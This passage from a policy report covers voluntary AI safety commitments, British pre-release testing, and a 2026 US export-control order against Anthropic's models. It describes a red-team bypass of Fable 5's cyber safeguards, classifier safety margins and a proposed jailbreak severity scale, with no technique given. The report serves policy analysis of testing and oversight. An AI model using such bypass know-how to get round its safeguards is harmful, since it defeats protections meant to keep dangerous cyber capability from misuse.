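Two months later Politico reported that companies had not provided most of the access. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving the institute early access, and Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without allowing time for British tests. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had allowed some testing before release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected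 to companies having to meet burdensome requirements in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

The AI Security Institute published its first test results that May. They came from an April exercise on models that were already public, according to its *Fourth progress report*. This fits Politico's account but does not confirm it, because the institute could have tested unreleased models and kept the results confidential.

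It is also unclear which companies, if any, broke a promise. Sunak may have overstated what they had agreed to. Or the companies may have agreed in general terms, then found the practical details harder than they expected, such as providing secure access to an unfinished model in the last weeks before a launch. A dated, written agreement would have settled the matter, though some companies might have refused to sign one.

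### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Critics could point to more definite wording in the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. When asked about this in April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had been tested before release. Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after release and a longer report in late June.

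On 29 August, in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused the company of breaking its word (PauseAI UK, *Dear Sir Demis*, 2025). *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes their two main complaints. The first was that Google had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but the report was late and thin. The second was that it had promised to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing, but would not confirm whether the AI Security Institute had.

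Google, which had looked like the most cooperative company in 2024, replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the British institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But it also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5, its best model, with the institute only after releasing it in March.

Google's defence relied partly on having labelled the March version a "preview". If a preview is not a release, a report published before the final version is on time. That reading is hard to accept for a model that anyone could use, because the label does not make a dangerous ability less dangerous. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name each outside tester and give the dates of its tests.

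Nolan reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. OpenAI's argument seemed reasonable, since it already sold more capable models. But a developer can narrow a promise by deciding for itself which models the promise covers.

### Seventeen days without access

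British testing became more regular after this. The institute had already worked on ChatGPT Agent, and in early September 2026 it tested OpenAI's Astra, which the company rated as having "critical" cyber capability. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. The institute also signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

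The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download them. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight Chinese models, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers can also study a closed model after its release, but by then attackers can use it too.

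In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, says this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, but that claim is difficult to reconcile with the reports about Claude 3. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

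The reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had examined them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also helps to run the American access scheme. An official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to three models the companies had launched two days earlier: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

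The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, says the change allows developers to share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the Trump administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the beginning of September.

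Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that testing would continue, but he would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, because Britain was relying on another country's technology (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

In this episode the developers were responding to their own government's request to stop British testing, not simply losing interest in it. The American government had far more power over them than Britain did. A British statute requiring access would have given the companies a legal duty to weigh against the American request. It might not have been enough, since a company could delay its launch in Britain and obey the American government.

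### The law that Britain promised

British governments have talked about such a statute for almost three years. In February 2024 the Conservative government set out long-term plans for "future binding requirements". Labour won that year's election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

By mid-November 2026 the AI Security Institute still had no legal power to compel a company to share a model, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations in September that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*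 (2026), the institute says it wants to help the industry write those standards and is not seeking to mandate requirements.

Parliament has been more impatient. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten protections that Britain lacks, including statutory powers for access to models, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development. The committee can only make recommendations. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but bills from individual members seldom pass without the government's support.

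Compelling the companies might reduce their goodwill toward the institute, but the events of September showed that this goodwill is of little use when a more powerful government objects.

### European carmakers and the 140-gram pledge

In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) pledged that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than the 1995 average of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers accepted the same target for 2009. The companies covered by the three pledges accounted for about 90% of car sales in the European Union, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a summary of the agreements.

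ACEA missed its target by 10 grams or more, according to the Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008*. Its members therefore delivered at most 36 grams of the promised 46-gram cut, or about 78%. That is a real improvement, but the pledge did not cause all of it. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the environmental campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the cleaner models that carmakers introduced in 2008 to record oil prices, new taxes based on emissions and the approach of binding regulation.

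The pledge encouraged free riding because it committed each association to an average across its members, so a company that did nothing broke no commitment of its own. In 2008 BMW cut the average emissions of its new cars by 10% and Mazda by 8.2%, while nine of the 14 large manufacturers cut theirs by 4% or less.

By 2006 it was clear that ACEA would miss the target, and Transport & Environment says that recognising this failure inspired the law that followed. In April 2009 the European Union adopted Regulation 443/2009, which limited average emissions from new cars to 130 grams per kilometre by 2012 (European Parliament, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 2009). The regulation gave manufacturers individual targets and charged those that exceeded theirs. The European Commission (2009) then said it no longer needed to monitor progress towards the voluntary pledges.

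Regulation came 11 years after the pledge. If a government waits for a similar failure before regulating frontier AI, developers might release a dozen generations of models in the meantime, and the damage might be less gradual than that from slightly higher carbon dioxide emissions.

### Crop consultations and the law behind them

American crop developers, by contrast, routinely consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the safety of food from genetically engineered plants before selling it, although participation is voluntary, according to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*. The agency has invited these consultations since the 1990s and completed the first in 1994. The American Seed Trade Association (ASTA, 2026) counts about 200 completed consultations and believes that nearly all genetically engineered varieties sold for food have been through the process.

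A developer submits a summary of its safety and nutrition data, and the agency asks questions until it has no more. It does not approve the crop. The company remains legally responsible for selling safe food, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives that responsibility some force in two ways:

- If a new plant contains a harmful substance, the FDA can treat food made from it as adulterated. It can then ask a court to order the seizure of the food or to stop its sale, and people who sell adulterated food can face prosecution.
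- If genetic engineering adds a substance that experts do not generally recognise as safe, the substance may count as a food additive. The developer then needs the FDA's approval before sale, and food containing an unapproved additive is illegal.

A company that skips the consultation therefore risks losing its harvest if it has misread the law. Consulting lets it find out beforehand whether the agency sees a problem, and costs little compared with years of plant breeding. Grain buyers also have reason to avoid a crop that might later be recalled.

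Other agencies make it even harder for developers to go unnoticed. The FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* explains that the Department of Agriculture oversees the planting and field testing of engineered crops, and that the Environmental Protection Agency registers any pesticide that a plant is engineered to produce. Many developers therefore have to deal with federal regulators well before the voluntary step.

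No comparable federal law backs requests for access to AI models, and an AI developer usually needs no other permit to bring a model to market.

### What separates the schemes

| Scheme | What companies were asked to do | Who could check | Result | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Keep eight broad promises on safety, security and trust | Outsiders, from what companies published | An average of 53.3% of indicators met | None that required these steps |
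| Seoul commitments | Set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework | Outsiders, from the frameworks | 12 of 20 published one | None when companies signed |
| British testing | Give access before release, on unpublished terms | The institute and the developers | Patchy at first, then regular, with an interruption in 2026 | None |
| Carmakers' pledge | Reach a collective average of 140 g/km | The European Commission, from sales data | Missed by at least 10 g/km | None until 2009 |
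| Crop consultations | Discuss safety data before sale | The FDA | Nearly complete participation | Food safety law, whether or not a company consults |

Legal backing probably explains most of the difference between crops and cars. American food law punishes companies for selling unsafe food, not for declining to consult, but a consultation makes such a sale less likely. In the bargaining model, taking part visibly lowers the developer's expected loss.

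How well companies keep a commitment also depends on how much it burdens them. A crop developer can usually talk to the FDA while it waits for other approvals, whereas a carmaker had to spend money on every cleaner car and might lose buyers who preferred heavier ones. Early access to an AI model can resemble either case, depending on whether it delays the launch.

The carmakers missed the target in their pledge, even though it was exact and the Commission tracked their progress every year. The measurements settled the argument about whether the pledge had failed, so lawmakers could move on to a replacement. For the AI pledges, that argument can go on indefinitely. In 2025 Google insisted that it was keeping its promises while 60 parliamentarians insisted that it wasn't, and there was no agreed test to show who was right.

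### Why the comparison is weak

These results measure different things. The crop figure is a participation rate, the car figure is an outcome, and the White House scores depend on what companies disclosed. The carmakers' scheme would look excellent if judged by participation alone, since companies with about 90% of the market had joined. The number of crop consultations doesn't measure how much safer they made food. ASTA notes that most of them concerned widely grown crops whose nutritional content developers had not set out to change, and these may have been easy cases.

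Companies that sign early may be those that find signing easiest. In the White House study, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored an average of 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the next eight 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already fitted the commitments better. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so it is impossible to tell how much of their good behaviour the pledges caused.

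A similar bias affects schemes as a whole. Governments tend to replace voluntary schemes that fail, as the European Union did in 2009, so a scheme that has lasted 30 years, such as the crop consultations, is likely to be among the best. The consultations show that near-complete voluntary participation is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often a new scheme will achieve it.

Missing data causes the most trouble in the British case. The institute doesn't publish a full list of the models it has tested or the dates it received them, so outsiders can't calculate what share of frontier releases it saw in time. News reports fill some of the gaps, but journalists are more likely to write about a refusal than a routine test, and confidentiality may prevent a cooperative company from correcting the record. The dates and testers' names that the parliamentarians requested from Google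 would largely solve this problem if every developer supplied them, and would reveal very little about how a model works.

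## Export controls as compulsion: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces little more than criticism. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, export control law, to cut off foreign access to two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

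### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives trusted organisations its strongest cyber models for defensive work.

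The government had tested Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent weeks attacking the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks. Forlini dates the government's security work on the two models to the weeks after their release, but that was evidently a second round. A person close to Anthropic, cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said that the government had also approved the launch. Executive Order 14409 gave officials no power to approve or forbid a release, so this may mean only that nobody objected.

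Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get the company to pause the models and sent its letter only when that failed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes another official, who complained that the company had not taken seriously enough a request to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in the first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. According to this source, executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and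 never refused to fix anything.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a company can be willing to repair a flaw and still decline to withdraw a new product within 90 minutes on evidence it has not seen. Declining would have been lawful at that point, since the request had no legal force.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to have a licence to send Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg story. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. He did not restrict American users, but Anthropic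 could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it could not keep serving Americans without risking a violation whenever a foreign customer logged in.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The administration treated the bypass as serious. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If so, anyone who learned the technique could have obtained abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely.

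Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its first statement, it said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

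Anthropic also explained why bypassing the safeguards does not necessarily expose the dangerous abilities behind them. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. The company had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would reach harmless tasks first. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got into this safety margin but no further.

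Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. Anthropic also says that CAISI testers examined both the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He testified that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Pressed on whether BIS had done this analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported praise for the original safeguards, although even very strong safeguards might be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model.

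The failure looks narrow on the public evidence. Anthropic named the models it had used for comparison, and an outsider with Amazon's report could repeat the test. But Anthropic chose the test, had a lot of money at stake, and was describing a report the public cannot read. Officials may also have had classified evidence.

The official who spoke to Axios also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that reasoning, the government mainly wanted time, as it does when it asks for access before a release, and repairing the bypass would not have been enough.

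### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and they requested answers by 26 June.

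On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The export controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

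The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes some sense if officials trusted a vetted group of users more than any safeguard, and it resembles the executive order's plan to give trusted partners early access.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane sets out the terms in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had committed to:

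- look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

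Anthropic's announcement and Spencer Fane's account of the letter both indicate that the formal controls had ended for both models, although S&P Global wrote in mid-July that the agency had only "partially reversed" the restriction. Some informal control seems to have continued. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This approval sounds much like licensing, which section 3(c) of the executive order does not authorise.

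### What an is-informed letter does

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this mostly through published rules that list types of items and require anyone sending them to certain countries to get a licence first.

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company, usually in confidence, that particular exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no draft rule or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a published rule. Kessler testified that a letter does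 not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review export licence applications.

A company that receives a letter can apply for a licence, but each export is illegal until BIS grants one. A wilful violation of the Act carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A company that considers a letter unlawful therefore takes a serious risk if it ignores the letter and waits for a court to decide.

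### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June.

One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the United States Code, part of the 2018 Act. Section 4817 covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An interagency process first identifies the technologies, with public notice and a chance to comment. Commerce then sets controls on them, and subsection (b)(1) allows it to start with interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

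Congress therefore expected Commerce to send such letters, but for technologies that had been through the first stage. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been on the market for three days. Commerce might argue that it identified AI more generally in 2018, when it asked for public comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but asking for comments on a candidate does not identify it. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had completed the process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

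The other ground is 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick cited this risk in his letter. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities give that claim some factual basis.

The difficulty is that the regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person everywhere, including British banks and Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for this. Commerce could fairly reply that controls on a few countries would be useless for an online service, because an intelligence officer can open an account from any country under any name. But that is at least as good an argument for requiring Anthropic to check its customers' identities, and those checks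 would have left most customers with access.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both powers apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. However, the regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code in the United States to a foreign person as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An order about exports could therefore affect Anthropic's foreign engineers in California.

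It is much less clear that a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export, because the model stays on a server and the customer gets only its answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control.

| What Commerce might control | Whom this would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can get at the weights | Ordinary users never receive them |
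| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | It justifies blocking all answers only if the safeguards cannot be trusted |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face and the control on weights the best fit. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and covered all foreign access to them, so it comes closest to the last row of the table, which is the hardest to defend.

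BIS itself took the position, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An agency can change its position, but it is awkward to threaten prosecution for conduct that its published advice treats as lawful.

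Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds arguments from the text of the regulations. In 2016 BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release of the source code.

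Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models, so it could hardly deny that remote use can transfer some of a model's abilities. The essay replies that distillation resembles reconstructing source code from object code, and that both take too much work for ordinary use to count as a release. The comparison is good, but it may weaken if distillation becomes much easier. Even then, distillation would be a better reason to limit very heavy users than to ban every foreign customer.

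Controlling the model's answers would avoid the problem of release, since users plainly receive them. But the essay notes that Lutnick did not mention individual answers or specify which controlled items they might help someone build. It also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for widely disseminated software. That defence seems weaker, because Anthropic gave users access to Fable 5 but never distributed the software itself.

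### What Congress has and has not done

On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle part of this dispute. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let Commerce control remote access to American goods, software or technology if their use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate version went to the Banking Committee in December 2025, and Mayer Brown described the legislation as still pending at the end of June.

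The bill's supporters implied that the power was missing. The Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) stated that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. This is evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but not proof that the power was missing, because Congress sometimes passes a bill to remove doubt, and a bill that has passed only one chamber does not change the law. The steel seizure case differs because Congress had considered and rejected the power that Truman used, whereas here it had not finished granting the power.

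The president can also impose economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But this law may be no better than export controls as a basis for controlling access to a model. It bars controls on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers, and the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

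The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself took a more cautious route in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It restricts remote use by controlling exports of the physical chips, so BIS does not need to show that remote use is an export.

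The new rule does not strengthen the legal basis for the June controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally deletes the classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could publish technical criteria for models of concern, so that every developer would know what was likely to trigger controls. A letter is still the quickest way for officials to stop another model.

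### Why no court decided the question

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts normally check whether an agency followed proper procedure and had good reasons for its decision, but Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from this review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its powers.

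An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's place on a Commerce Department blacklist because the company had not shown that the agency had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed again how rarely such claims succeed. The strongest challenge to the June letter would probably be that Commerce skipped the first stage of section 4817, if it did. The argument about remote access depends on the meaning of "release", and showing that Commerce misread the word might not be enough to win.

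Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. Legion is an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*) and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also claimed protection for informational materials.

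The court never ruled on these arguments because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recorded on 31 July. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the letters is not neutral. Legion might have been able to continue. The Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) that the government cannot end a case just by stopping the challenged conduct, unless it shows that it is not likely to resume it, and Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to do so. But Legion had regained access to the model, and a small company has little reason to pay for a test case.

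Future challengers will have the same problem, because an order that lasts 18 days can do serious commercial damage and still end before a judge has heard full argument.

### OpenAI's staged release

While Anthropic's models were under export controls, OpenAI limited the initial release of its own new models at the government's request. It announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, after showing the government what the models could do. It released them first to a "small group of trusted partners", whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI's explanation that this "short-term step" was the best route to wider availability within weeks, while the company worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July.

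Officials had not yet finished the access scheme's benchmark or framework, so OpenAI agreed to a version of the trusted-partner stage before any written procedure existed. Axios reported that the company had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

The delays were similar in length, but OpenAI's customers were waiting for a product they had never used, while Anthropic's had at most a few hours' warning before losing one that some had already built into their work.

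### Whether the order gave developers more reason to cooperate

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The executive order contains no such warning.

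Developers cooperated more in the following weeks. OpenAI staged its release. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its own technical staff working beside the evaluators. It also promised computing power for government testing and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) took this as an attempt to avoid further delays. Developers' reported agreement to the framework in August and the September pause in British testing followed the same pattern. Several companies had signed testing agreements before June, so the export controls cannot explain all of this, but they must have made refusing look riskier.

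Spencer Fane goes further, arguing that orders backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". The argument is persuasive for a developer that officials have already asked to hold back a model. It is less persuasive for the scheme as a whole, because officials would need to find an export and show some risk to national security in each case, and the legal theory might fail if a company with enough money and patience fought it.

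The more serious problem for the scheme, as the bargaining model suggests, is that Anthropic had already taken most of the steps in the scheme. The government had tested Fable 5 before launch and, by one account, approved it, so testing alone seems to offer little protection.

Agreeing to withdraw Fable 5 on the afternoon of 12 June might have protected the company. The episode therefore gave developers a strong reason to comply with officials' short-notice requests and a much weaker reason to submit models for testing. Yet only testing has anything like agreed terms. Officials can ask for anything at short notice, and a developer that refuses cannot easily tell whether a licence requirement will follow.

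Testing did help Anthropic afterwards. CAISI's staff were able to examine the repaired safeguards within days, and their approval probably made it easier for Lutnick to withdraw the controls. A developer that hadn't worked with CAISI might have waited longer. This case suggests that cooperation may shorten a sanction even if it doesn't prevent one.

How other companies read the episode also depends on why they think officials chose Anthropic. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and a judge later found the government's measures in that dispute "illegal and baseless" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth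 celebrated the letter. This evidence that the controls were a punishment is circumstantial, since Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. But a company that sees the controls as punishment will conclude that staying on good terms with the administration matters more than careful testing.

The controls may also have made people more reluctant to report flaws in models. Amazon's researchers found a flaw, the government learned of it, and within days Amazon's own cloud customers had lost access to the model. Anthropic has nonetheless promised to notify officials whenever it identifies a significant jailbreak, though its reports could be used as evidence for another order.

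To make the consequences more predictable, Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily others could discover it.

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same things. Officials might have scored it differently. A shared scale would at least have shown where the two sides disagreed. But it will help developers only if the government agrees to act on the scores, and Lutnick's letter of 30 June contains no such commitment.

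In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the letter met none of these conditions. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

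## Government purchasing, blacklisting and the limits set by courts

Export controls limit whom an AI developer can serve. As a customer, the federal government can also pressure a developer by refusing its products and, more powerfully, by telling other suppliers not to use them. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, did both to Anthropic in early 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on military uses of its models. The dispute was about how the military could use a model it had already bought, not about testing before release. But in the resulting cases, two federal courts had to consider what officials may do when a frontier developer refuses their demands, and they reached different answers.

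### How a customer applies pressure

The mildest purchasing tool is a contract term. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). An agency could also use a contract term to ask for pre-release access.

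Sellers usually need approvals before they can win government work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get clearance for classified projects, and it needed a separate security certification for cloud services. Many agencies get their software through shared platforms. When the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform in February, every agency relying on the platform lost them at once.

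Agencies can also decline to buy from a company, and the Supreme Court has given them broad freedom to choose their suppliers since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Excluding a company from other firms' government work is much harsher. Under the ordinary procedure, called debarment, contractors generally cannot give an excluded company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for off-the-shelf products. The company receives notice and a chance to respond. Some national security statutes allow faster exclusion through a supply chain risk designation, which is a finding that a supplier endangers national security.

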